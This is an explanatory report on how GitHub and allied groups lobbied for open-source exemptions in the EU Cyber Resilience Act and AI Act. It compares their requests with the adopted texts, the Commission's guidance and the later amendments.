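# GitHub's push for open-source exemptions in the EU Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

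## Why did open-source developers need a special rule in two EU laws?

Open-source software is software whose source code is public and whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. In 2022 and 2023 the European Union was writing two laws that affected it: the Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products, and the AI Act, on artificial intelligence. Both put duties on whoever supplies a product. GitHub, the American company that runs the largest website for storing and jointly developing code, lobbied EU lawmakers so that people who publish free code would not have the same duties as companies that sell products. It lobbied both alone and with other groups, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Creative Commons, which writes free licences. Both laws passed in 2024 with special rules for open source.

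### What the two laws are for

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with insecure products. GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024) gives the examples of cheap connected devices that attackers take over, smartphones that stop getting security updates after a couple of years, and apps that leak user data. The opening recitals of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) add that buyers lack the information to pick secure products. The act covers almost any hardware or software that connects to a device or a network, though cars and medical devices have their own rules.

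Before selling such a product, the manufacturer must assess its security risks, design it to meet a list of essential requirements, write technical documentation and attach the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods. After the sale, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. It must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Fines for breaking the main duties run up to €15 million or, for a company, 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

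The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. GitHub's chief legal officer wrote in *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence* (McKinley, 2023) that a company must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation and oversight before it can sell or deploy a system, and that these requirements vary with the system and its use. Systems that run critical infrastructure or decide who gets a job or a university place count as high-risk. The act bans a few uses. It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the adaptable models behind products such as ChatGPT. These models were not yet a public concern when the Commission wrote its first draft.

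### Who carries the duties

Both laws follow the approach the EU has long used for toys and machinery. The main duties begin when a person or company places a product on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. That supplier is then responsible for the product. The AI Act also places duties on organisations that use AI systems, but the heaviest ones fall on the supplier. This approach makes sense for toys, because one company designs the toy, puts its name on the box and can include the cost of testing in the price.

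The Cyber Resilience Act treats software supplied as part of a commercial activity as being on the market, and therefore subject to its rules, even if nobody pays for it. A free phone app may earn its owner a great deal from users' personal data, and lawmakers did not want to exempt such apps. As a result, open-source developers could not claim an exemption just because they charged nothing.

Suppose a volunteer writes a small timer library, which is reusable code that counts time and sends an alert, and publishes it on GitHub. A company then builds it into a baby monitor that it sells across Europe. (*Understanding the Cyber Resilience Act*, an explainer by Ramaswami and Boehm (2023) for the Linux Foundation, is the source of the timer example, with a car, a virtual server and a nuclear reactor as possible end uses.) The company is clearly a manufacturer. The volunteer has also developed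 software and published it under her own name, and people in the EU use it. Whether she is a manufacturer too depends almost entirely on the words "commercial activity".

If the Cyber Resilience Act treated a volunteer who maintains timer code as a manufacturer, she would have to write a security risk assessment without knowing how her software is used. Ramaswami and Boehm traced this problem to the act's assumptions that developers know best how to fix a flaw and that fixing it at the source is easier than leaving it to users. The volunteer probably does know the timer better than anyone else, but the second assumption is only partly true. Although she can publish a corrected version, she has no list of the companies that use her code, no way to get the correction into a product such as a baby monitor, and no revenue to pay for paperwork.

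Product law is built around a single maker, which an open-source project may not have. Perhaps forty people have worked on the timer over ten years, some of them on their employers' time. GitHub's *Partnering with EU policymakers to ensure the Cyber Resilience Act works* lists the settings in which people write open source: companies, governments, nonprofits, universities, informal communities, and alone at home.

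Some open-source developers do receive money, which complicates things further. Users send donations, nonprofits charge for technical support for software they give away, and companies pay staff to maintain free projects they depend on. Each of these looks a little like trade, and if the baby-monitor company starts sending the volunteer €50 a month, it is not obvious whether she has gone into business. GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* (2023) cites a Parliament draft that generally protected non-profit donations but made an exception for recurring donations from companies.

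Open-source developers already addressed responsibility in their licences. The MIT License, one of the most common, disclaims all warranty. GitHub, in *Making the Cyber Resilience Act work for open source software developers* (2023), argued that such terms make it explicit that whoever builds on the code is responsible for complying with the law. The Internet Society, in *The EU’s Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (2022), doubted that disclaimers would be enough, since commercial sellers could easily put the same kind of clause in their own contracts and avoid the act too. This objection seems right, so protection for volunteers had to come from the wording of the law.

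If free code is in nearly every product, a law that ignored it would leave a large gap, and GitHub itself cited a finding that 97 percent of code bases contain open-source components. GitHub replied that the weak point is often a company that uses the code and is slow to install a fix the open-source project has already released. It gave the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that failed to apply an available patch in 2017 and lost sensitive data on nearly 150 million people. One case does not show how often this happens, and some flaws surely stay in free code because nobody has time to look for them. Still, the case supports putting the duty to check on the company with paying customers, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. Under the Act, the baby-monitor company must take care over the components it builds in, including free ones. If it finds a flaw in the timer, it must tell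 the maintainer (the person who decides which changes the project accepts) and share any fix it has written.

The AI Act raises the same difficulty. A researcher might publish a small language model for free, and someone else might use it in software that ranks job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but the researcher may never have thought about hiring and cannot write a risk plan for it. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the act might treat open-source projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems". Unlike a timer, though, a very capable model can be dangerous in many people's hands at once, whatever its publisher intended, which gives lawmakers a reason to keep some duties on the publisher. GitHub partly accepted this, describing the exemption it wanted as one that took account of the risks of some AI systems.

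### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then each agree on their own version. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council meet with the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that produces the final text. Parliament and the Council then formally adopt it. Both laws are regulations, so they apply directly in every member state without implementing national laws.

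GitHub lobbied at each of these stages. It sent the Commission its paper on the Cyber Resilience Act in January 2023. A week before a committee vote that July, it urged developers to write to their members of Parliament, explaining that the committee's text could become Parliament's position without a vote of the full chamber. For the AI Act, it published a joint paper with its allies in time for the trilogue. The results of this lobbying are hard to trace because the negotiations took place behind closed doors. Anyone can compare the drafts with the final law, but that alone does not show whose arguments led to the changes.

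An exemption's place in the law also matters. An EU regulation opens with numbered recitals, which give the reasons for it, followed by articles, which contain the rules. Recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site. The volunteer with the timer library would much rather have her exemption in an article, where it would be a binding rule. In a recital, it would only give her lawyer a good argument about how to read an article.

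The Commission's proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act put the exemption in Recital 10. GitHub asked lawmakers to rewrite the recital and also to put the exemption into Article 2, which sets the act's scope. A recital does have the advantage of room for examples, such as a donation that is acceptable and a support contract that is not. An article has to define the exemption in a few exact words, and companies with good lawyers will look for ways to qualify.

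### The timetable

| Step | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 15 September 2022 | April 2021 |
| Vote on Parliament's position | 19 July 2023 (committee) | 14 June 2023 (full Parliament) |
| Trilogue deal | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| Signature | 23 October 2024 | 13 June 2024 |
| Entry into force | 10 December 2024 | 1 August 2024 |
| First duties apply | 11 September 2026 (reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents) | 2 February 2025 (banned uses); 2 August 2025 (general-purpose AI models) |
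| Main product duties apply | 11 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone high-risk systems); 2 August 2028 (high-risk AI in regulated products) |

The passage of the two laws mostly overlapped, so the same small group of open-source advocates often worked on both. The AI Act started earlier and came into force first, but its high-risk rules have since been delayed. They were due on 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, moved them to the dates in the table, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the act. The Cyber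 Resilience Act has kept to its dates. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, the date given in the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). As of December 2026, manufacturers' full duties are still a year away.

### What GitHub had at stake

GitHub, which Microsoft has owned since 2018, counted over 94 million developers on its site in January 2023, nearly 14 million of them in the EU. It also runs npm, a service from which programmers download ready-made components, mostly for JavaScript, and GitHub Sponsors, through which people and companies give money to open-source developers. GitHub sells its own products too, including GitHub Enterprise Server, which businesses install on their own machines, and Copilot, an AI assistant that writes code. It therefore sells AI as well as hosting the work of people who build it.

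GitHub presented itself in Brussels as a voice for developers, a role it dates to 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. It did speak for developers, but it also had its own liability to consider. EU product law gives duties to distributors as well as manufacturers, and a distributor is anyone further down the supply chain who makes a product available on the market without changing it. If hosting code counted as distribution, GitHub could have had duties for an enormous number of packages it had never checked. GitHub asked lawmakers to rule this out for code-hosting sites and package services, while accepting that the law could sensibly cover app stores. The request would also have helped nonprofit and community services, such as those behind the Debian operating system and the Rust programming language, though GitHub had the most to lose of any host.

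The rules on donations also affected GitHub's business, since a developer who feared becoming a manufacturer by accepting money would have good reason to avoid GitHub Sponsors. GitHub's interests were more mixed on the main question of who should be responsible for free code inside a paid product. GitHub and Microsoft both sell software that contains open-source components, and GitHub acknowledged that Enterprise Server would be a product under the act. A rule that makes sellers check those components gives both companies more work, but it also protects the supply of free code they rely on.

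Some of GitHub's requests were ones an ordinary software vendor would make. It wanted lawmakers to delete the requirement that products ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities, because it thought manufacturers might be unable to meet it. Volunteers not covered by the act would gain nothing from that change. The paper discloses GitHub's hosting business, npm, Sponsors and Enterprise Server, but does not mention Microsoft.

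GitHub's own interest in an exemption does not make the argument for protecting volunteers a cover. The Internet Society had published its objections in October 2022, three months before GitHub's paper, and one of its concerns was a hobbyist sharing firmware on GitHub.

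## What did GitHub ask for in the Cyber Resilience Act, and what did it get?

The European Commission's first draft, proposed in September 2022, was already meant to exempt most open-source software. Recital 10 excluded free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It listed practices that could make an activity commercial, which were charging for the software, charging for technical support, earning money from other services through a software platform, and using personal data for purposes beyond security, compatibility and interoperability. The technical support criterion was a problem for nonprofits that charged only enough to cover their costs, because the draft made no exception for them.

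### Five changes in January 2023

In a paper of 23 January 2023, GitHub proposed instead that the act cover open-source software only when someone offered it as a "paid or monetised product". Charging for the program or for subscriptions to updates would still count, and GitHub kept the Commission's criteria on platforms and personal data. Support contracts, consulting and sponsorships would not count. GitHub gave the example of NLnet Labs, a nonprofit that builds open-source software and sells support for it, and argued that selling support does not make the software itself a paid product.

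"Commercial activity" describes what a person does, and a maintainer who takes donations and sells consulting does things that look like business, so she may have no idea whether a regulator would call her one. "Paid or monetised product" describes the software, and she can usually tell whether she charges for her code.

GitHub wanted the same test in Article 2, where it would be legally binding. It cited other EU legislation to argue that code-hosting sites and package services should be spared distributors' duties. The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, already shields hosts from liability under certain conditions. A draft law on product liability would hold a platform liable as a distributor only if it presented the product or enabled the sale, and then failed to identify a responsible business in the EU. GitHub asked for similar precision in the Cyber Resilience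 Act.

The paper also asked lawmakers to separate components from finished products. GitHub Enterprise Server would have product duties, while libgit2, a component other programs use to track changes to code, would not. As written, this request went further than open source needed, because it would also have helped companies that sell closed-source components, whose customers can fairly expect the seller to take responsibility for what they bought.

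GitHub's remaining request concerned Annex I, the list of security requirements. It wanted lawmakers to delete the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities and to drop or qualify the words "without delay" in the duty to fix flaws. It argued that software makers rank flaws by risk, and that some flaws do no harm in practice because an attacker cannot reach them. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, makers also often keep a flaw private until a fix is ready, and a rule to act at once could upset that timing.

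### Parliament's draft in July 2023

By the summer, the draft from Parliament's industry committee partly met these requests. It included a recital on hosting, let developers charge for support at cost, and stated in Article 2 that the act covered open-source software only if it was supplied commercially. But it also added new signs of commercial activity, and on 12 July GitHub published a post opposing the draft.

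One of GitHub's complaints was about donations, which the draft allowed if the recipient did not aim to make a profit, "unless such donations are made by commercial entities and are recurring in nature". A volunteer could therefore be treated as a manufacturer for accepting €50 a month from a company, but might not be for accepting a single large gift from it. GitHub warned that less money would reach maintainers who were already close to burnout.

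GitHub also objected to how the draft treated projects with company developers. The committee took "a fully decentralised development model" as a sign of non-commercial work. A project would generally be commercial if its main contributors worked for companies and they or their employers controlled which changes went in. GitHub said that any project would have to comply if a company employee had commit rights, the power to change the code directly. That overstated the draft, which applied the test only to main contributors. But the worry was fair, because a project's legal status could change when its lead developer took a new job, and cautious maintainers might respond by shutting out company employees.

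GitHub's third complaint was that manufacturers would have to tell ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting a flaw, even if no fix existed. It argued that news of an unpatched flaw should go only to people who can help fix it. The draft did require ENISA to share such reports on a need-to-know basis. GitHub reproduced this safeguard below its post but did not discuss it.

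GitHub asked developers to write to their members of Parliament before the vote on 19 July, but members backed the draft that month, according to BetaNews' *The EU Cyber-Resilience Act's approach to open source must be reconsidered*. National governments approved their own version, the Council text, in the same month, and open-source producers feared that lawmakers had ignored them, according to Computing's *EU Cyber Resilience Act is a threat to open source in Europe*. GitHub was more hopeful. It had told readers that the Council text better matched how people build open source, and that the trilogue could still produce a good law despite Parliament's flawed position.

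### What the adopted act contains

The table compares GitHub's requests with the act as published in the Official Journal, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

| GitHub's request | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only a "paid or monetised product" | "Commercial activity" stays, but free software that its maker does not monetise falls outside it (Recitals 15 and 18) | Partly adopted |
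| Leave paid support out | Support can count as commercial if the price does more than recover costs (Recital 15) | Partly adopted |
| Put the exemption in Article 2 | No open-source exemption in Article 2 | Refused |
| No distributor duties for code platforms | Hosting alone is not supply on the market (Recital 20) | Adopted, in a recital |
| No product duties for components | Open-source components count only if their maker monetises them (Recital 18); other components on the market are products (Article 3) | Partly adopted |
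| Delete the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities | Ban stays (Annex I) | Refused |
| Drop or qualify "without delay" | Words stay (Annex I) | Refused |
| Do not penalise recurring company donations | Manufacturers' money does not in itself make a project commercial (Recital 18) | Adopted |
| Do not penalise projects with company developers | Manufacturers' contributions do not in itself make a project commercial (Recital 18) | Adopted |
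| Do not spread news of unpatched flaws | 24-hour deadline stays, but authorities can hold reports back (Articles 14 and 16) | Partly adopted |

The refusal on Article 2 mattered less for GitHub than it might seem. That article excludes medical devices, cars and military products, among others, and does not exclude open source. But the act applies only to products on the market, which Article 3 defines as those supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The binding text therefore leaves out free software supplied outside any commercial activity. Most disputes are likely to be about what makes free software commercial, which the act explains only in a non-binding recital.

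Lawmakers reversed the committee's approach to company involvement. Under Recital 18, whether the supply of software is commercial should depend on whether its maker monetises it, not on how it was developed or who paid for the work. The volunteer from the earlier example can accept code from the baby-monitor company's engineers without becoming a manufacturer.

GitHub's argument about harmless flaws also had some success, even though the ban stayed. Article 3 defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an attacker could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". A flaw in code that no attacker can reach does not seem to meet that definition.

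The reporting rules still require a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Each report goes to ENISA and to a national incident-response team. That team can delay passing it to other countries, for instance while the people handling the flaw are coordinating its disclosure. In exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only general information. Manufacturers therefore still have to share details of an unpatched flaw early, but fewer people need to see them.

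### The new category of steward

GitHub did not ask for the act's main novelty, the open-source software steward, in any of its 2023 texts. A steward is a legal person, such as a company, foundation or association, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products meant for commercial use and keeps them viable, but is not their manufacturer. Support can mean hosting the code, managing the project or steering its development. Because a steward must be a legal person, an individual maintainer cannot be one.

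Software can count as meant for commercial use if manufacturers build it into their products and regularly contribute code or money to it. The committee's draft would have treated recurring funding from companies as a sign that the recipient was a manufacturer. Under the final act, such funding can at most help to qualify an organisation as a steward.

Article 24 first requires a steward to write a cybersecurity policy. The policy must encourage secure development and explain how the project documents and fixes vulnerabilities. It must also encourage developers to report vulnerabilities voluntarily and to share information about them within the open-source community. The steward must cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, to reduce risks from the software, and must give them the policy if they make a reasoned request.

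A steward also has reporting duties, though they are narrower than a manufacturer's. It must report actively exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in developing the software. It must report severe incidents, and tell users about them, to the extent that the incidents affect the systems it provides for development. A steward does not carry out a manufacturer's conformity assessment and may not put the CE mark on the software.

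Authorities also cannot fine open-source stewards, although a drafting error briefly made this unclear. As first published, Article 64(10) exempted stewards from the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 but not from those in paragraph 2, which are the highest and cover breaches of the reporting rules that partly apply to stewards. A correction in the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) changes the range to paragraphs 2 to 9. The intention was already clear from Recital 120, under which member states should not impose other financial penalties on stewards either.

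### How the Commission reads the rules

On 27 July 2026 the Commission published guidance on the act, running to more than 80 pages according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but national authorities are likely to follow it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out. The guidance's treatment of open source, set out in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), settles several common cases.

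A lone maintainer with a donation link stays outside the act. Recital 15 had left some doubt, because it lists donations above costs as a possible sign of commercial activity but also protects donations accepted without a profit motive. A volunteer with almost no costs could exceed them with a single gift. The Commission says a donation link does not show an intention to profit, even if the donations exceed the costs. This changes if a "donation" is in effect the price of getting the software or some of its features.

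A foundation that looks after free software used in commercial products is not a manufacturer if it charges nothing for the software, but it will probably be a steward. It can also offer paid support, training or consulting as a separate option without placing the software on the market. This reading gives GitHub much of what it wanted on support in January 2023, but a court could depart from the document that contains it.

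A company that offers a free and a paid edition of its software is a manufacturer for the paid edition and has a steward's duties for the free one, even if the two share almost all their code. A private individual who offers both has full duties for the paid edition and none for the free one.

Under the Act, a supplier places software on the market, even if it charges nothing, when users must let it process their personal data for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. The supplier then has the full duties of a manufacturer. GitHub's proposed rewrite of Recital 10 would have had much the same effect.

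The guidance also helps with projects that have many developers by placing responsibility on whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases. People who only contribute code are not responsible.

Manufacturers have had reporting duties since 11 September 2026, including for products they sold before that date. Stewards' duties all appear to begin on 11 December 2027, along with manufacturers' remaining duties, because stewards' reporting duty comes from Article 24, which is not among the parts of the act that apply early.

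### The case for covering company-backed projects

EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, wanted to protect volunteers but proposed a narrower exemption than GitHub's. It would have covered open-source projects run not-for-profit or by micro-enterprises, while a large company's free software would have stayed under the act.

There is a good argument against exempting open-source software that one company controls. A company with hundreds of engineers can publish a free database, decide alone which changes to accept, and benefit when other businesses depend on it. It knows the code and can afford the paperwork, so the reasons for exempting a volunteer hardly apply. A broad exemption might even encourage companies to give away software they would otherwise have to certify.

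In its draft, the committee tried to cover such companies by looking at who employed the developers and who controlled the code. But this also covers projects in which companies jointly maintain software they all use, which a security law should encourage. A monetisation test targets such companies more accurately. Under the guidance, a company that gives software away to monetise other products or services can still be a manufacturer. The test is weaker for free editions of paid products. Users of a free edition may run nearly the same code as paying customers, yet the company has only a steward's duties for that edition and faces no fines.

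### Public money for maintainers

GitHub argued for public funding alongside its legal requests. In its January 2023 paper, it recommended that the EU study and perhaps copy Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which uses government money to support developers who maintain strategically important open-source projects. GitHub repeated the point in March 2023, calling such support a promising complement to joint security efforts by companies and foundations.

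The act creates no such fund. It does allow the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, which manufacturers could pay for, and it requires manufacturers to share their fixes with maintainers, but neither replaces a salary. In December 2024 GitHub was still calling for larger public programmes, and had opened its own fund for project security. It also warned that companies preparing for the act might send demands to maintainers, who would spend hours with lawyers only to learn that they had no obligation to meet them.

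### How much credit belongs to GitHub?

In the same December 2024 post, GitHub wrote that its "joint effort has paid off", a modest claim that shares the credit with partners. One similarity in wording supports it. GitHub's January 2023 paper discussed "package managers and code hosting and collaboration platforms". Six months later, the committee's draft stated that "most package managers, code hosting and collaboration platforms" should not count as distributors. The close match suggests that someone involved in the drafting had read GitHub's paper, or another text with the same phrase.

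On the other open-source points, GitHub was one of many organizations making their case. OpenForum Europe sent the Commission objections to Recital 10 in January 2023, supported by the Eclipse Foundation and four other groups, and the Open Source Initiative's *What is the Cyber Resilience Act and why it's dangerous* reproduces another submission. NLnet Labs also campaigned on its own behalf. In December 2023, Aertsen added a note to *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act* saying that the final text was addressing the concerns he had raised there.

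The timing also makes it hard to credit the July appeal for the change of direction on donations and company developers. The committee backed its draft anyway, and GitHub already preferred the Council's text before it asked anyone to write to Parliament. The change may owe more to national governments than to the developers who contacted their representatives. *Free and Open in the Latest Draft of the EU Cyber Resilience* (Mitchell, 2024) reproduced a draft from 20 December 2023 that treats "an intention to monetise" as a sign of commercial activity, a phrase missing from the committee's July text. GitHub may also have helped to persuade the governments, but its public posts do not show that. Its requests on Annex I, which mattered to software vendors in general, brought the least change.

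## What did GitHub and its allies ask for in the AI Act?

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act placed duties on suppliers of AI systems, meaning software that turns inputs into predictions, decisions or content. It barely covered the components of those systems. In Recital 60, the Commission asked suppliers of tools, data and pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate" with the supplier of the finished system. A researcher who only published a model had little reason to worry. That changed when national governments, and then Parliament, wrote rules for general-purpose AI, and GitHub revised its requests in response to their drafts.

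### A model is not a system

GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper dated 20 October, contains the first detailed requests. GitHub argued that a trained model is only one of six layers of software that a working AI system needs. Others include the code that runs the model and the screen through which people use it. GitHub therefore wanted a recital stating that code and models "incapable of producing outputs directly" are not AI systems. The description of the software is accurate, but the missing layers may be easy to add. GitHub's own examples of them, TensorFlow Serving and Streamlit, are tools that anyone can download from its site.

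GitHub also asked lawmakers to extend the act's research exemption to the sharing of open-source code and models, and to clarify that code-hosting sites are not distributors of AI systems. It thought liability law would be enough for general-purpose models. A draft AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for injured people to sue the supplier of an AI system, and GitHub expected suppliers to protect themselves by choosing well-documented models.

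GitHub asked for a limited exemption. Under its wording for Article 2, the act would apply to an open-source AI system once someone supplied it for payment or put it into service, even for free, as a high-risk system. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. A charity that gave employers a free program for ranking job applicants would have had duties under the act. GitHub said it wanted to avoid giving companies a "perverse incentive" to open-source their systems just to escape regulation.

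This was stricter than GitHub's position on the Cyber Resilience Act, which it wanted to cover only paid or monetised products. The October paper cited that act's Recital 10 as an example for the AI Act to follow, but three months later GitHub asked lawmakers to rewrite the recital.

### The Council's rules for general-purpose AI

GitHub asked the Council to delete two passages from its September 2022 draft, which had added a new category for general-purpose AI systems. Makers intend these systems for broad functions such as translation or image recognition, and other companies can build them into many products. The first passage applied the definition however the maker supplied the system, "including as open source software". The second, Article 4a(2), applied the duties for these systems even to a pre-trained model that its user would train further.

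Both are still in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the text that went to ministers for approval on 6 December. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, a note by a European think tank that later joined GitHub's campaign, records that the general-purpose rules had not changed since September. A general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose would have to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them. Its provider, the person or organisation that supplies it under their own name, would also have to give companies building on it the information needed to comply.

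The Council offered an exemption to providers who explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the accompanying instructions, in good faith and without sufficient reason to expect misuse. A small research group could easily have written such an exclusion. But a provider who learned of misuse also had to take measures to prevent more of it, which is hard for someone who has already given the model away.

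### The case in public

Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, made a broader claim in *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI* than the October paper did. On 3 February 2023, he told a policy summit in Brussels that open-source developers should be exempt from the AI Act. He wanted the burden to fall on those who ship products, because developers are often volunteers without compliance departments. The speech contained no exception for high-risk systems. GitHub later described it as building on its proposal for a tailored exemption, so the two may have differed only in emphasis.

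Dohmke's main example does not fit well with the picture of the open-source developer as a volunteer. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, came from university researchers in Munich with support from a non-profit, an open-source collective and two companies. Dohmke said training it cost more than €500,000. Volunteers later improved it until it could run on a phone, but the group that trained the original had far more funding than the maintainer of a timer library.

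### One sentence in Parliament's draft

By March 2023, members of Parliament had drafted an exemption for free and open-source AI components, such as models, datasets and code. In April, GitHub and seven other organisations wrote to four members working on the act. The letter, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, was also signed by Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Wikimedia, OpenForum Europe, EleutherAI (which builds open language models) and LAION (a German non-profit that publishes datasets for training image models). The signatories accepted that the act should cover commercial systems and high-risk ones, but asked Parliament to delete the sentence that denied the exemption to general-purpose models.

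The signatories illustrated the burden with a research project in which EleutherAI had released 16 language models, each in 154 versions saved at different stages of training. Article 28b would have required registration in an EU database. If every version counted as a separate model, EleutherAI would have had to make 2,464 entries (154 × 16), the highest possible figure. Article 28b did not settle how to count versions, so an authority could reasonably have treated them as stages of 16 models and asked for 16 entries.

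The request failed. Two parliamentary committees agreed on their text on 11 May, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). Open Future's *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee* notes that the open-source exemption still left out foundation models. This was Parliament's new term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

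### What Parliament adopted

The full Parliament approved its position on 14 June. Its recitals, in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), gave open-source developers much of what GitHub had sought:

- Recital 12a left free and open-source AI components outside the act unless a provider supplied them as part of a high-risk system, or of one that the act banned or made subject to transparency rules.
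- Recital 12b stated that neither developing components collaboratively nor posting them on an open repository amounts to placing them on the market or putting them into service.
- Recital 12c freed their developers from any duty to help companies that build on their work, while encouraging them to publish documentation.

Article 2(5e) made the exemption in Recital 12a binding, but its last sentence said the exemption "shall not apply to foundation models". Article 28b, which listed the duties for those models, expressly covered models under free and open-source licences, so deleting that sentence would not have been enough to exempt them from those duties.

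McKinley, GitHub's chief legal officer, urged lawmakers in July to keep Parliament's exemption, but doubted that non-profits and academics could meet duties designed for products. She did not object to Recital 12b's list of signs of commercial activity, which included charging for technical support, although GitHub had opposed almost identical wording in the Cyber Resilience Act that January. Perhaps GitHub thought keeping the exemption mattered more than disputing one criterion.

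### The joint paper's five recommendations

On 26 July 2023, GitHub and five of the letter's other signatories published a paper for the trilogue, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Wikimedia and OpenForum Europe did not sign it. The coalition asked negotiators to:

1. Define "AI component", a term that Parliament had used without explaining which parts of a system it covered.
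2. Make clear that developing open-source AI components together and posting them in public repositories does not bring developers under the act.
3. Keep Parliament's proposed AI Office, which would coordinate national regulators, and have it work with open-source developers.
4. Allow limited testing in real-world conditions under the research exemption.
5. Set duties for foundation models in proportion to how developers build them and how people use them.

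On testing, the coalition preferred the Council's broader research exemption to Parliament's Article 2(5d), which exempted research before a system's release but not tests in real-world conditions. Researchers often put a model online as a demo so that outsiders can look for its weaknesses, and the coalition feared that this would count as a real-world test. It thought the Council's version would permit limited demos, though it recognised that Parliament wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rules by calling a working service an experiment.

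The coalition cited the Cyber Resilience Act as a precedent. It described the drafts of that law as "agnostic" about who develops the code, so that corporate developers could work on open source freely. Two weeks earlier, GitHub had criticized the draft from Parliament's industry committee for regulating projects with corporate developers, and the committee had since adopted that draft. The coalition's description may have fit the Council's version, which GitHub preferred, but it did not fit Parliament's.

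### The objections to Article 28b

The biggest obstacle, according to EleutherAI and its partners, was the quality management system, a set of procedures for checking that work meets a standard. They argued that it assumes there is a final product to set the standard, and staff who know both the law and the technology. The Council's draft lends this some support, since it proposed to exempt the smallest businesses from this duty for high-risk systems, calling it one of the most costly. Parliament had softened the duty slightly by letting providers experiment with how they met it.

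The coalition had less reason to worry about outside auditors. It feared that Article 28b(2)(a) might force volunteers to hire specialists to examine their models, but the article mentioned independent experts only as an example of an appropriate method, after the words "such as". A provider could therefore have argued that its own tests were enough.

On energy, the coalition pointed out that open projects often train on computers they do not control. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,200 researchers, trained its language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, and only the operator of such a machine can measure its energy use accurately. Parliament had postponed the duty to follow energy-saving standards until those standards existed. Parliament also wanted developers to design models so that their energy use could be measured and logged, which is difficult without the operator's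 help.

Providers would also have had to keep technical documentation available to authorities for ten years. Storing the files is cheap, but an informal group may have nobody to take responsibility for them. EleutherAI, for example, spent nearly three years as a group of volunteers before becoming a legal entity.

Peter Cihon, a policy manager at GitHub, called the foundation-model rules "controversial" in Tech Brew's *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access*. The article described the rules as requiring "full control of the development chain", a phrase that comes from the coalition and does not appear in Article 28b. Several of the duties do assume, as the phrase suggests, that one organisation chooses the data, runs the computers and will still exist in ten years.

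### Two tiers of duties

The coalition proposed splitting the duties in Article 28b into two sets. A baseline set would apply to all foundation models put into service or made available on the market. The remaining duties would apply only to models made available on the market and to models above a certain threshold that were put into service. The coalition proposed no figure for the threshold and left the AI Office to set it.

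| Article 28b | Duty | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| (2a) | Identify, reduce and document foreseeable risks | Baseline |
| (2b) | Use only datasets under proper governance, with checks for bias | Baseline |
| (2c) | Reach appropriate levels of performance, safety and cybersecurity | Upper |
| (2d) | Apply energy-saving standards and make energy use measurable | Upper |
| (2e) | Write technical documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model | Baseline |
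| (2f) | Set up a quality management system | Upper |
| (2g) | Register the model in the EU database | Upper |
| (3) | Keep the technical documentation available for ten years | Upper |
| (4) | For generative AI: meet transparency rules, guard against illegal content and summarise the copyrighted training data | Baseline |

The baseline included training generative models with safeguards against illegal output. It also included the risk duty in (2a), although the coalition had complained about auditors under the same point. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), a post announcing the paper, stressed that the signatories were not seeking a full exemption for open-source foundation models.

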